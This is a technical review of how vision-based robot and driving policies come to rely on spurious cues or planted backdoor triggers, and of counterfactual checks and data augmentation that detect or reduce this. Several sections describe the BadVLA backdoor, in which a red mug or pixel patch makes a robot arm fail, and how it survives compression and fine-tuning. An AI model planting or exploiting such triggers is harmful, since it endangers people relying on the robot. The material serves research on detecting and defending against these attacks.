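# Counterfactual checks against spurious cues and backdoor triggers in vision-based control policies

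## Spurious cues, backdoor triggers and the what-if question

A vision-based control policy is a learned function that turns camera images into actions for a robot or vehicle, such as a change of steering angle or a movement of a gripper. Developers often train these policies on recordings of people doing the task. A policy trained this way can come to depend on a visual cue that should not affect its actions. The dependence may be an accident of the recordings, or an attacker may have planted it. Researchers have tried to detect and reduce such dependence by asking what the policy would have done without the cue.

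The standard example of an accidental cue comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two neural networks of the same design learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. The first receives images of the windshield and dashboard, and the second receives the same images with the dashboard blacked out. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes, so the first network can closely match the driver in the recordings by braking whenever the light is on. This doesn't work on the road, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking. With the light hidden, the second network learns to brake for pedestrians and drives better despite having less information.

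A robot arm can have a fault that looks much the same from outside. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *BadVLA*, produced a simulated arm that completed at least 95% of its household tasks but failed at nearly all of them when a red mug was in view. The mug was not in the way, and the untampered model still succeeded in 93% to 97% of attempts with it there. The tampered arm failed because the researchers, playing the attacker, had linked the mug to failure during training.

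### Why ordinary tests miss both faults

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) defines a policy as the part of a system that selects actions or sequences of actions. Imitation learning trains a policy on pairs (X, A), where X is what the sensors showed at some moment and A is what the expert did. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, fits a function π so that π(X) is as close as possible to A over all the pairs. This objective does not distinguish the expert's reasons for an action from other features that happened to accompany them. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the action in the training data but is not a reason for it. Causal confusion is a policy's reliance on spurious cues instead of the causes of the expert's actions.

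Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers make them by taking a vision-language model, already trained on large amounts of images and text, and training it further to output actions. Another survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), writes such a policy as π(A_t | o_t), where o_t contains the current camera images, a written instruction and the robot's physical state, and A_t is a short sequence of future actions. In OpenVLA, the main open model tested in *BadVLA*, each action is seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it.

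The usual test would not catch the brake-light network. It sets aside some of the expert's recordings and checks how well the policy predicts them, and in those recordings the light still comes on whenever the driver brakes, so relying on the light improves the score. De Haan and colleagues found this pattern in the video game Pong, where they printed a symbol for the player's previous action on the screen. The policy that saw the symbol predicted held-out expert moves better than the policy that did not, but scored worse when it played. De Haan and colleagues also cite earlier driving results by Wang and colleagues. A simulated car whose policy could see its own past positions did better on held-out data, but it covered little more than half the distance of a car without that history and had nearly twice the collisions.

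The problem persists in larger models. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, trained a small add-on module to correct a VLA's movements, using moments when a human operator took over. In a small simulated test, the VLA alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a module that received the VLA's intended action as input lowered success to 40%, while a module that received only the size of the intended movement raised it to 95%. Guo, Dong and colleagues call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

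Ordinary test data miss the effect of the red mug for the simpler reason that they contain no red mug. As *FlipVLA* (2026), a later attack study, points out, a backdoored model behaves normally in scenes without the trigger, so an evaluation that never includes the trigger may never expose the fault. This makes the fault harder to notice than the one in the brake-light case. An afternoon of driving would show that something was wrong with the first network, but months of normal operation might not show anything wrong with the arm.

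### Accidental cues and planted triggers

A policy relies on an accidental cue only as long as the cue matches the right action in the training data. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed this on a real robot arm in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They fine-tuned a VLA called π0 on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and its own object to pick up. When they gave the second set's instruction with the camera in the first set's position, the arm followed the viewpoint, ignored the instruction and carried out the first task. Success on such swapped combinations was 20%. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, success on the swapped combinations rose to 75%. Human judges also scored how far the arm followed the viewpoint, and that score fell from 0.6 to 0.

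Xing and colleagues also explain why this works with a formula for how much an irrelevant factor, such as viewpoint, reveals about a relevant one, such as the target object, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two equally weighted sets of demonstrations that share no viewpoints or objects, and within which the two factors vary independently, the value is 4/(C + 4). C is the total variety (entropy, in bits) of both factors within both sets. If each set has one viewpoint and one object, C is 0 and the value is 1, so the viewpoint completely identifies the object. If each factor takes two equally likely values in each set, C is 4 and the value is one half. Adding viewpoints does not always help, however. When the team raised their number from two to ten but gave every task a viewpoint of its own, a smaller VLA's success on new combinations fell to zero.

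A backdoor trigger is a cue that an attacker has tied to bad behaviour during training. The policy behaves normally when the cue is absent. The attacker can choose a cue that always accompanies the bad behaviour in the training data and is rare enough that users are unlikely to come across it by chance. Adding ordinary data then does little to weaken the association, because none of that data contradicts it. If the trigger is a red mug, for example, more demonstrations without one carry no information about what a robot arm should do when one is present.

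*BadVLA* gives a sense of how strong such an association can be. The researchers attacked OpenVLA with three kinds of trigger and tested it on four sets of simulated tasks.

| Trigger in view | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block of pixels | 95.0–96.7% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Red mug | 95.0–100% | 0–5% | 97.8% |
| Red stick | 93.3–100% | 0–5% | 96.1% |

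The untampered model scored between 95.0% and 98.3% without a trigger, so the attack did little harm to normal performance. The attack success rate in the last column measures how far the attacked model falls below the untampered one when the trigger is present, and is reduced for damage to normal behaviour, which might give the attack away. It equals (1 − s/s₀) × (c/c₀), capped at 100%, where s and c are the attacked model's success rates with and without the trigger, and s₀ and c₀ are the untampered model's. On one set of tasks, for example, the attacked model succeeded 5.0% of the time with the stick present and 93.3% without it. The untampered model scored 96.7% in both cases, so the attack success rate is 91.5%.

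Compressing the image or adding random noise barely weakened the attack. JPEG compression at a quality setting of 20% lowered the average attack success rate from 98.8% to 97.7%. The highest level of random noise tested lowered it to 94.1%, but also began to reduce the robot's normal performance. Because the trigger still worked after this much degradation, it cannot lie in the fine detail of the pixels. Further training also did little to remove the backdoor. After fine-tuning on a different set of tasks, the backdoored models succeeded on the new tasks 70% to 100% of the time, and the attack success rate on those tasks ranged from 71% to 100%.

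These numbers are limited because they come from tests in simulation, and the attacker had full access to the model during training. Such access is a strong assumption but a plausible one. A customer may pay an outside firm to train a model, or may download one that somebody has already tampered with, which is the case that the defence study *TrustVLA* (2026) considers. The *BadVLA* attack also only makes the robot fail, without controlling how. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor that triggers a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker.

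### Where to ask the what-if question

The same test, a counterfactual check, can be applied to the brake light and the mug. It takes an input x, makes a copy x′ with the cue changed or removed and everything else left alone, and compares π(x) with π(x′). If the network stops braking when the light is removed from the image but the pedestrian is still there, it was relying on the light. How much such a comparison proves depends on the causal structure of the task, which de Haan and colleagues analysed formally. The more immediate difficulty is that somebody has to know which cue to remove. A developer might well think of the dashboard, but only the attacker has any reason to think of the mug.

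Developers can apply the what-if question during training, before there is a finished policy to test. They add edited copies of the demonstrations, each labelled with the action that is right after the edit. This is called counterfactual augmentation. Xing and colleagues, for instance, swapped objects between images from different scenes, so that the background no longer indicated which object was present. The method adds no computation while the robot is running, but the developer must control the training and have some idea of which features are irrelevant.

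Somebody who has downloaded a finished model has no such control, and has to apply the what-if question to the camera images while the robot is working. *TrustVLA* assumes that the user can alter each image before the model receives it and can inspect the model's internal activity, but has no examples of the trigger and does not know its position, size or appearance. A defence therefore has to find the suspicious part of the image before it can test what would happen without it. Several groups have tested such defences on the BadVLA attack.

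The model can also be trained to write out the what-if question itself. *Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving model to put its plan into a few standard phrases and, in difficult scenes, to answer the question "If I follow this plan, what would happen and is that desirable?" The model may then change a plan to accelerate towards an intersection into a plan to slow down and yield before it computes a path. This what-if differs from the other two because it examines the planned action and leaves the cue in place, whereas editing an image changes the cue and tests how the policy responds. A model could therefore reason sensibly about its plan and still have misread the scene because of a spurious cue. The approach also assumes that the written plan actually steers the vehicle.

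### LIBERO and displacement error

Many studies of robot-arm policies report success rates on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *LIBERO* (2023) to study robots that learn one task after another. It has 130 tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations that people recorded by remote control. A task counts as done when every condition in its goal holds, for instance that the bowl is on the plate. Three of its suites have ten tasks each, and each varies one thing: where the objects are (Spatial), which object to move (Object) or what to do with them (Goal). Of the other 100 tasks, 90 are short and ten are long. The long ones make up LIBERO-Long, which some papers call LIBERO-10.

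A policy can score well on LIBERO by memorising positions, because the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025). When they removed the bottle that the arm was supposed to pick up, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place. Fei, Wang and colleagues made broader changes to the scenes in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025). The success rate of π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved, and to 6.6% when the arm started from a different pose.

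Newer models have closed much of this gap. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus, with no extra training for the variants. Guo and colleagues tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra on putting a mug into a microwave, a LIBERO-Plus task they chose because an older VLA did badly on it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 94.8% of the time, and 99.6% once its prompts included an operator's corrections.

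Driving studies tend to measure distances instead. A driving policy outputs a trajectory, a list of points that the vehicle should reach at set times. Average displacement error (ADE) is the average distance in metres between matching points of two trajectories. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between their endpoints. If the matching points of two three-point trajectories are 0, 1 and 2 metres apart, the ADE is 1 metre and the FDE is 2 metres.

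Usually one of the two trajectories is a human driver's, so the number is an error in the ordinary sense. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two trajectories from the same model, before and after a change to its input. A large number then means that the change moved the vehicle's path a long way, but not whether the new path is better or worse.

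Some studies let the model propose several trajectories and report the minimum ADE, the error of the best one. Peng and colleagues use six. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) explains that this measure is lenient towards a model that is unsure which of several reasonable manoeuvres the human driver chose. A model with one good guess and five bad ones also scores well, so some papers report the average over all the proposals too.

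A low average error may be weak evidence that a policy uses its view of the road. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that removing a planner's view of the scene barely changed its error on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings. The error barely changed because the vehicle's own current motion already accounted for most of the score.

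## What removing a cue can and cannot prove

The counterfactual check puts a number on how much a policy depends on a cue. For a policy π, an input x and a cue c, the effect of the cue is

D(c, x) = d(π(x), π(x∖c)).

Here x∖c is the input with the cue removed, and d is a distance between two actions. For a vehicle, d might be the displacement error between two trajectories. For a robot arm, the choice of d is more arbitrary because actions combine movement, rotation and the opening of the gripper, and someone has to decide how many centimetres of movement count as much as a dropped object. Diffusion policies form an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so they can output different actions for the same image. The check must therefore use the same starting noise with and without the cue, or average over many runs.

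Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, used a version of this check to find out why a simulated drone kept failing. The policy was trained on about 5.5 million frames of an expert planner's flights through forests. On held-out frames, its velocity commands were off by a median of only 0.02 m/s, yet it completed none of its 60 missions. Lee replaced one input at a time with its value from another moment in the recordings. Replacing the camera image or the goal changed the command by a median of only 0.01 m/s, while replacing the drone's own last command changed it by 0.85 m/s. The policy was mostly repeating its last command, which is nearly always right in the expert's smooth flights, and barely responding to the trees.

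The result of a check also depends on its inputs, because a cue with little effect on one set of images may matter a great deal on another. Lee trained the drone further with DAgger, a method in which an expert labels the situations that the learner gets into by its own actions, and the learner trains on those labels as well. On the expert's recordings, swapping the image still changed the new policy's command by only 0.02 m/s. In situations that the drone had flown into by itself, the median change was 0.17 m/s, and in a tenth of them the change was at least 1.41 m/s.

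### Editing an image and changing the world

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use a lawn sprinkler to explain the difference between observing and intervening. If a farmer finds the sprinkler on, that is a clue to the season, and so to how much rain has fallen on the pavement. If the farmer switches the sprinkler on, it is no clue to the season. The probability that the pavement is slippery can therefore differ between the two cases. It is written p(s | d) when the farmer observes the sprinkler setting d, and p(s | do(d)) when the farmer chooses it. A counterfactual, in the strict sense, concerns a particular occasion in hindsight, such as whether the pavement would have been slippery with the sprinkler off, given the rain that actually fell today.

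Removing a cue from an image changes only the policy's input. A real scene without the cue would usually differ in other ways too. A junction without a stop sign would probably have no stop line, and the cars ahead might not have slowed down. If an editor deletes only the sign, a policy that relies on the line and the slowing cars will still brake. The check then finds no effect, although the same policy might drive straight through a real junction that never had a sign.

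The narrow edit is better for locating a fault inside a policy, because it isolates one input. Predicting how a vehicle will behave on roads without the sign requires scenes in which everything that goes with the sign has changed as well. Lee's swaps were narrow edits. If the drone had really issued a different command a moment earlier, it would also have been moving differently and its camera would have shown a slightly different view, but the swaps did not include these changes.

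### A large effect may be the right one

The formula gives a large value both for a stop sign that makes a car brake and for a red mug that makes a robot arm fail, because it measures only how much the action depends on the cue. Judging whether that dependence is legitimate requires an outside standard: an expert who can say what to do in the edited scene, a reward that scores the outcome, or a written specification of what may influence the action. With such a standard, a developer can compare π(x∖c) with the right action for the edited scene, as well as with the action before the edit. A small effect can also be a fault, as it was for the drone that hardly responded to its camera.

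Developers can't rely on a fixed list of bad cues, because the same cue may mislead one policy and be underused by another. A robot's past actions are an example. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well the previous action alone predicts the next one in human demonstrations and in trained policies. They divided the prediction error for the demonstrations by the error for the policy, so a ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are easier to predict from its earlier ones than a human's are. On three simulated tasks, older policies that predict a single best action scored above 1. Diffusion policies scored far below 1, and did better when the team trained them to reproduce their past actions along with the future ones. A developer who assumed that all dependence on past actions was spurious would have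 wrongly tried to reduce it in the diffusion policies.

Inferring the expert's reasons from the recordings is no easier. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that predicting the expert's action well from the available data does not establish how that action would change if someone set the current state to a different value.

### Searching for the expert's causes

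De Haan and colleagues developed a method to address that question. They represent the state at time t as n features, X, an unknown subset of which causes the expert's action, A. The previous state and action, Z, influence all the features, so a feature the expert ignores can still correlate with A. Once the learned policy takes over, its own actions determine Z, and the correlation may no longer hold.

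They treat any such shift as an intervention on X, so a robust policy must get p(A | do(X)) right. They then prove that a model that matches the expert on this quantity, for every state and action, must have the same causal graph, meaning the same arrows from features to action. The proof is that a feature has no arrow when intervening on it makes no difference to the action, so two models that match under all interventions also have the same arrows. This assumes that every arrow makes a detectable difference.

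Recordings may not be enough to find the causal graph. In MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the two features that the expert really used. The previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, and the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707. A standard statistical test measures how much information each feature adds once Z is known. All three features added less than 0.03 bits, and the spurious one added the most. The test fails because Z already almost determines the current state, so finding the real causes requires an experiment.

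De Haan and colleagues made five "confounded" tasks for their experiments, including the Pong game with the printed symbol. The others were MountainCar, the Atari games Enduro and UpNDown, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that also received the previous action as an extra number. Policies trained on the confounded versions either needed many more demonstrations to match policies trained without the extra cue, or never matched them.

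With n features, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2^n possible graphs. De Haan and colleagues train one network to cover all of them:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G).

G is a list of n zeros and ones, and X ⊙ G sets a feature to zero wherever G has a zero. Training draws a new G at random each time. The network also receives G, so it can tell a missing feature from one whose value is zero. For the Atari games, another network first compresses the image into 30 or 50 numbers that are meant to vary independently. Even with 30 features, there are about a billion possible graphs G.

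The second stage looks for the best graph. It scores a sample of graphs, fits a linear regression that gives every feature a weight, and draws further graphs in proportion to exp⟨w, G⟩, where w is the list of weights. The search thus has to estimate only n weights. De Haan and colleagues tried two ways to score a graph:

- **Expert queries.** They collect states by running the mixture of policies, pick those on which the policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and score each graph by its agreement with the answers.
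- **Trial in the environment.** They run the policy for one graph through a whole episode and use the total reward as the score.

With either kind of scoring, the search has the outside standard that the bare check lacks. Both kinds picked out the true causes on MountainCar and Hopper. After tens of episodes, scoring by trial brought rewards close to those of policies that had never seen the extra cue. GAIL, which trains a policy to produce trajectories like the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do the same on Hopper. Scoring by expert queries closed only part of the gap, but it did better than DAgger with the same number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar, and tens of thousands on Hopper, to reach similar rewards.

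The Atari results are more mixed. Trial improved performance in all three games, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched a policy trained on the same kind of compressed images without the symbol. Expert queries didn't work on these games, and De Haan and colleagues suggest this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for the reward. To test whether random masking helps without any search, they also ran the network with every feature switched on, which improved performance only in UpNDown. They checked what the search had selected in Pong by redrawing the screen with new values for the rejected features. The printed symbol changed, while the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

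### Causal confusion or distribution shift

In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same search to a simulated two-armed robot that passes a red cube from one hand to the other. Six other cubes sat in fixed places in every training scene. When the team removed them, an ordinary policy's success rate fell from 89% to 23%. With the search, it was 82%. A mask chosen at random gave 48%, so a good part of the gain came from training with masks and not from finding the right one. Training on scenes with varying numbers of extra cubes did better still, at 91%.

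Chen and colleagues also dispute that the features have to be independent of one another, and prove that the expert's rule can be recovered even when features influence each other. But in earlier experiments by de Haan and colleagues, scrambling the MountainCar features so that each number mixed relevant and irrelevant information lowered the reward after trial from −137 to −145, and the reward after expert queries from −140 to −165. These results are compatible because a rule may be recoverable in principle even when no available switch turns off the spurious part alone.

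Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. In statistics, a confounder is a common cause that distorts the apparent relation between two variables, which is a problem when it is unrecorded. In de Haan and colleagues' tasks, the previous state and action are recorded. Spencer and colleagues argue that ordinary behavioural cloning would find the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation. They attribute the failures to limited data, or to a network that cannot represent the expert's rule, made worse by feedback. One wrong decision to brake becomes part of the next input, which makes the policy more likely to brake again, and the policy drifts into situations that the expert never demonstrated.

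This drift can cause many mistakes. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the situations the expert visits. Over T steps, the bound on its total mistakes grows with T²ε, whereas with DAgger it can grow with Tε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, Tε is 1, but T²ε is 100, which allows a mistake at every step. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty. If the policy can represent the expert's rule, more data is enough. If it can't, but the expert sometimes visits every situation the policy will reach, a simulator and the existing recordings can correct the drift. If the policy reaches situations the expert never visits, somebody has to ask the expert what to do in them.

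In support, Spencer and colleagues report that plain cloning came close to the expert on most of seven standard control tasks, and that de Haan and colleagues' experiments gave reasonable results when repeated with stronger optimisation and different networks. They concede that a truly unrecorded cause would do harm even with unlimited data, and that de Haan and colleagues' search can need far fewer queries than DAgger. They also object that the search requires an expert, but this applies only to the version that queries one. The version that tries policies out needs only the total reward.

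Later evidence supports parts of both accounts. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 diffusion policies with different amounts of history. On two tasks that do not require memory, a long history hurt performance when demonstrations were scarce, but it hurt less as the team added demonstrations. One common network design failed in many cases where another worked. These results fit the view that data and network design are to blame, and Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

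The drone result is harder to explain that way, because the policy was trained on millions of frames and DAgger should have corrected the drift. One round of DAgger raised success to 21.1% of 180 missions, but success fell to 12.8% after a second round, and both policies still copied the last command on the expert's recordings. Lee trained each version only once, so the drop between rounds may be partly chance.

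Guo and colleagues describe a case in which the shortcut is part of the task. Their add-on module learns the difference between an operator's action and the VLA's intended action. They prove that if the module also receives the intended action as input, learning the difference is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, whatever the amount of data. A small module cannot learn the whole action from a handful of corrections, so here too the shortcut's damage depends partly on limited capacity and data.

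Editing a robot's camera images also cannot reveal a cause that the camera never recorded. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, consider things that the expert could see but the recordings omit, and disturbances that neither the expert nor the learner could see. The expert's policy then generally cannot be identified from recordings. Shao and colleagues make it recoverable, as far as the recorded history allows, by assuming that the disturbances are added to the action and stop having an influence after a known number of steps.

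### Single, joint and redundant cues

Even with a clear standard, removing one cue at a time can miss a policy's dependence on a cue. Suppose a policy has learned one of three rules for taking a bad action, and cues A and B are both in view.

| The bad action requires | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bad | Normal | Bad | Normal |
| A and B together | Bad | Normal | Normal | Normal |
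| Either A or B | Bad | Bad | Bad | Normal |

If a policy misbehaves only when two cues are both present, removing either one restores normal behaviour, so single removals expose the problem. If either cue is enough to cause the misbehaviour, removing just one has no effect, and a developer might conclude that both are harmless. Adding a single cue to a clean scene exposes cues that are each sufficient, but misses cues that work only together.

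Real inputs contain a lot of redundancy, so a policy that loses one cue can use another. After Lee withheld the last command and retrained the drone policy, the new policy copied the measured velocity, which carries nearly the same information. Swapping the velocity now changed the command by 1.17 m/s. When Lee withheld both the last command and the velocity, in a version that also had the DAgger data, the image and the goal finally affected the command, by 0.43 and 0.42 m/s. But removing the shortcuts was not enough to make the drone fly well. This policy fitted the expert's recordings much less closely and succeeded in only 13.3% of missions.

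The time needed to test combinations of patches grows quickly with their size. If a developer divides an image into a 16-by-16 grid, there are 256 single patches to remove, 32,640 pairs and 2,763,520 triples. At 10 milliseconds per run of the policy, testing the single patches takes under three seconds, the pairs more than five minutes and the triples nearly eight hours. These times are for one camera image, and the policy may need a new action several times a second.

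An object can also cover several patches, and half a mug may still be enough to set off the behaviour. If the cue is a single object, one can test connected regions instead of arbitrary combinations of patches. The grid contains 18,496 rectangles, fewer than the number of patch pairs, but testing rectangles doesn't help with two cues on opposite sides of the image.

Random masks, like those in de Haan and colleagues' search, are another way to reduce the amount of testing. A developer can remove about half the patches at random, many times over, and fit a weight for each patch. Under the either-or rule, the bad action always occurs when A is visible, and occurs half the time when A is hidden, because B is then visible half the time. A and B therefore each get a weight of one half, so the method detects the redundant pair that single removals miss. But two cues that work only together get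 the same weights, so the weights don't distinguish the two rules. The method also becomes less sensitive as redundancy grows. With ten cues, any one of which is enough to cause the bad action, each weight falls to 1/512.

### When the edit itself changes the action

An image with half its patches missing is unlike any image in an ordinary policy's training data, and even a single black rectangle adds a new feature. If the action changes after the edit, the cause may be the missing cue or the added rectangle.

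Chen and colleagues' robot shows how much an unfamiliar input can affect performance. Their network had trained with about half of its image features switched off at random, so the complete image was unfamiliar to it. When they switched on all 153,600 features, success fell to 2%. They suggest that the irrelevant information and the lack of training on such inputs were both to blame. The result supports de Haan and colleagues' choice to train with masks before testing with them, because a policy that has never trained with a feature removed gives little reliable information about the effect of removing it.

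There may also be no neutral value to put in the cue's place. Setting the drone's last command to zero replaces the cue with a command to hover rather than removing it. The cloned policy responded to this edit with a velocity of 0.57 m/s. Pure copying would have given zero, so this edit alone would have made the copying look weaker than the swaps showed it to be.

A simple control is to blank a region that should not matter, such as a piece of bare wall the same size as the suspicious object. If this changes the action as much as blanking the object does, the effect probably comes from the blank patch. Filling the object's region in several ways also helps, since an effect that appears with only one filling is more likely to come from that filling. Inpainting replaces the region with plausible background, which avoids the obvious rectangle but may introduce new details.

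Replacing a cue with a real value from elsewhere is a more specific test than removing it, because the direction of the resulting change is informative as well as its size. When Lee gave the drone the last command from another moment, its new command came within a median of 0.31 m/s of the expert's action at that other moment. Actions at two randomly chosen moments differed by 1.13 m/s. An input that only disrupted the policy would not be expected to move its command towards that particular action.

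## Training policies on edited scenes

A counterfactual check can show that a trained policy depends on the wrong cue, but it does not correct the policy. Counterfactual augmentation uses the edited inputs as training data. Suppose a developer has a recording of a robot arm putting a carrot in a bowl in front of a blue wall. The developer chooses a factor to change, such as the wall's colour, and makes a copy of the recording with a green wall. The developer must then decide which actions are right for the edited scene. The wall's colour should not affect how the arm moves, so the copy keeps the expert's actions. The developer adds the copy to the demonstrations and retrains the policy on this larger set, in which the blue wall is a less reliable guide to the action.

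Other edits change the correct action. If the carrot moves ten centimetres to the left, the gripper has to follow it. If the instruction names a plate instead of the bowl, the movement has to end at the plate. These edits teach a policy to respond to what was changed, but they require a new action label, for example from a geometric calculation or a second policy. Edits that keep the action are easy to label because the recorded action still applies, and they teach the policy to ignore the change.

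### Recombining recorded scenes

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduced CoDA, an influential early method. The paper explains it with billiards. Any two balls may collide during a game, but at most moments they are too far apart to affect each other. CoDA can therefore combine one ball's movement from one recording with the other ball's movement from another, creating a physically possible moment that nobody recorded.

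CoDA works on pairs of recorded steps, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. The state is a list of objects. For each step, a mask marks which objects and actions influence which objects. CoDA takes a group of objects that is independent of everything else in both steps, swaps it between them, and recomputes the mask for the combined step. It discards the result if the group is no longer independent, for instance because the swap has put two balls in contact. With n recorded steps and m independent parts there are up to n^m combinations, so 1,000 steps with three parts could give a billion.

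Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a reward rather than from an expert's actions. In a version of Pong with a ball and two paddles, an agent trained on 50,000 recorded steps succeeded 22.8% of the time. Adding an equal number of recombined steps raised this to 66.6%. With 250,000 recorded steps, the gain was smaller, from 78.2% to 85.0%. These agents received object positions instead of camera images, and the aim was to learn from less data. Pitis and colleagues also warn that a poor mask can create causally invalid data that makes the agent worse.

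*RoCoDA* (Ameperosa, Collins and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to imitation learning from camera images. It splits each demonstration into phases at the moments when the gripper opens or closes, and identifies which objects matter in each phase. It then gives the other objects positions from the same phase of a different demonstration, renders the new scene in a simulator, and keeps the expert's action the same. RoCoDA also makes edits that change the action. It moves the target object, applies the same shift and rotation to the gripper's path, and keeps only the runs that still complete that part of the task.

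Most of the benefit came from moving the target. On a simulated task of stacking three blocks, moving it raised success from 0.3% to 58.7%. Resampling the irrelevant objects as well raised success to 69.3%, but added only about two percentage points on two other tasks. A test with unfamiliar objects in the scene is closer to the problem of spurious cues. On one LIBERO task, the success rate of a policy trained without augmentation fell from 76.3% to 22.3% when such objects appeared, while the full method scored 99.3%. But MimicGen, an earlier method that moves targets without resampling the other objects, scored 99.0%, and CoDA's resampling alone scored 7.3%. This task therefore gives little evidence that editing the irrelevant objects made the policy robust.

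### Gaps in the training data

RoCoDA needs a simulator that can redraw the scene, but most real demonstrations exist only as video. Xing and colleagues measured how much the images varied in 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of such data, which holds more than a million robot recordings from many separate projects. Each dataset varied far less than common image datasets do, and the 27 datasets overlapped little. A camera angle or background can therefore reveal which dataset a scene came from, and so which tasks are likely. Three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three instead went to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs in only one of the datasets.

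The formula 4/(C + 4), for how much an irrelevant factor reveals about a relevant one, assumes that two datasets share nothing. Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit for datasets that overlap, which simplifies to

(4 − S)/(C + 4 − S).

C is again the variety within the datasets. S measures the overlap, from 0 when the datasets share no viewpoints or objects to 4 when they share all of them. If each dataset has two equally common viewpoints and two equally common objects, sharing one of each makes S equal to 2 and lowers the value from one half to at most one third.

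In controlled tests on LIBERO, the team trained three kinds of policy on two sets of demonstrations and varied the camera positions. Widening the range of viewpoints within each set, or bringing the two ranges closer together, raised success on swapped combinations from zero for all three policies, including π0, which had already trained on large robot datasets. The policies stopped using the viewpoint as a shortcut before they learned to do the task. Varying object positions helped the two policies that received instructions, but not the one that received only images.

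Xing and colleagues then tried to fill the gaps with edited images. For their real arm, they used an image-generation model to redraw each recording from the other camera's position. Success on swapped combinations rose from 20% to 55%, short of the 75% they reached with real recordings of a third object. Swapping objects between scenes lowered the judges' score for following the shortcut from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real arm, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. They did not report success rates for the object swaps, so the arm may have stopped following the shortcut without completing the right task. They also haven't tried either kind of edit on the full collection, where the computation needed to generate images and the errors in them could be serious obstacles.

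### Editing the target as well as the background

Randomising the background, the most obvious edit, may not be enough. In *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning*, Hattori, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) used 40 demonstrations to train a real robot to harvest artificial tomatoes and carrots. A person marked the crop and the inside of the pot in the first frame of each recording, and software tracked that region through the rest. They covered everything outside the region with complex fractal patterns. Inside it, they recoloured the tomatoes or pasted in extra carrot leaves, changes that should not alter the robot's action.

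The test scenes had unfamiliar objects in the background, and either tomatoes of a different colour or an additional carrot in the pot.

| Edits used in training | Tomatoes grasped | Carrots grasped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Background only | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Crop and pot only | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Both | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

When only the background was edited, the policy still depended on how the training crops looked. The combined result is impressive for so few demonstrations, but orange was one of the colours the team painted onto the training tomatoes, so the test with orange tomatoes repeated a change the policy had already seen. Someone who knew the crops also had to choose the edits, because the recordings don't show that an orange tomato needs the same grasp as a red one.

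### Keeping the image and changing the instruction

One remedy for a policy that ignores its instructions, as Xing and colleagues' arm did, is to edit the instruction and keep the image unchanged. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *CAST* that in most robot data the scene already reveals the task. If the camera shows a chest of drawers, the task is probably to open a drawer, so a policy can predict the action without using the instruction.

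They measure the problem with I(a; ℓ | o), the information that the instruction ℓ adds about the action a when the image o is already known. This is zero if the same image always leads to the same action. They show that

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o),

where c is a simple command, such as "turn left", that summarises the action. H stands for uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the same image appears with many different commands, and the second is small when the instruction settles which command applies. If four commands are equally common for an image and each instruction picks out exactly one, the instruction adds at least 2 bits. The link between this quantity and a robot's obedience is an assumption, as Glossop and colleagues acknowledge, but it explains their choice of edits.

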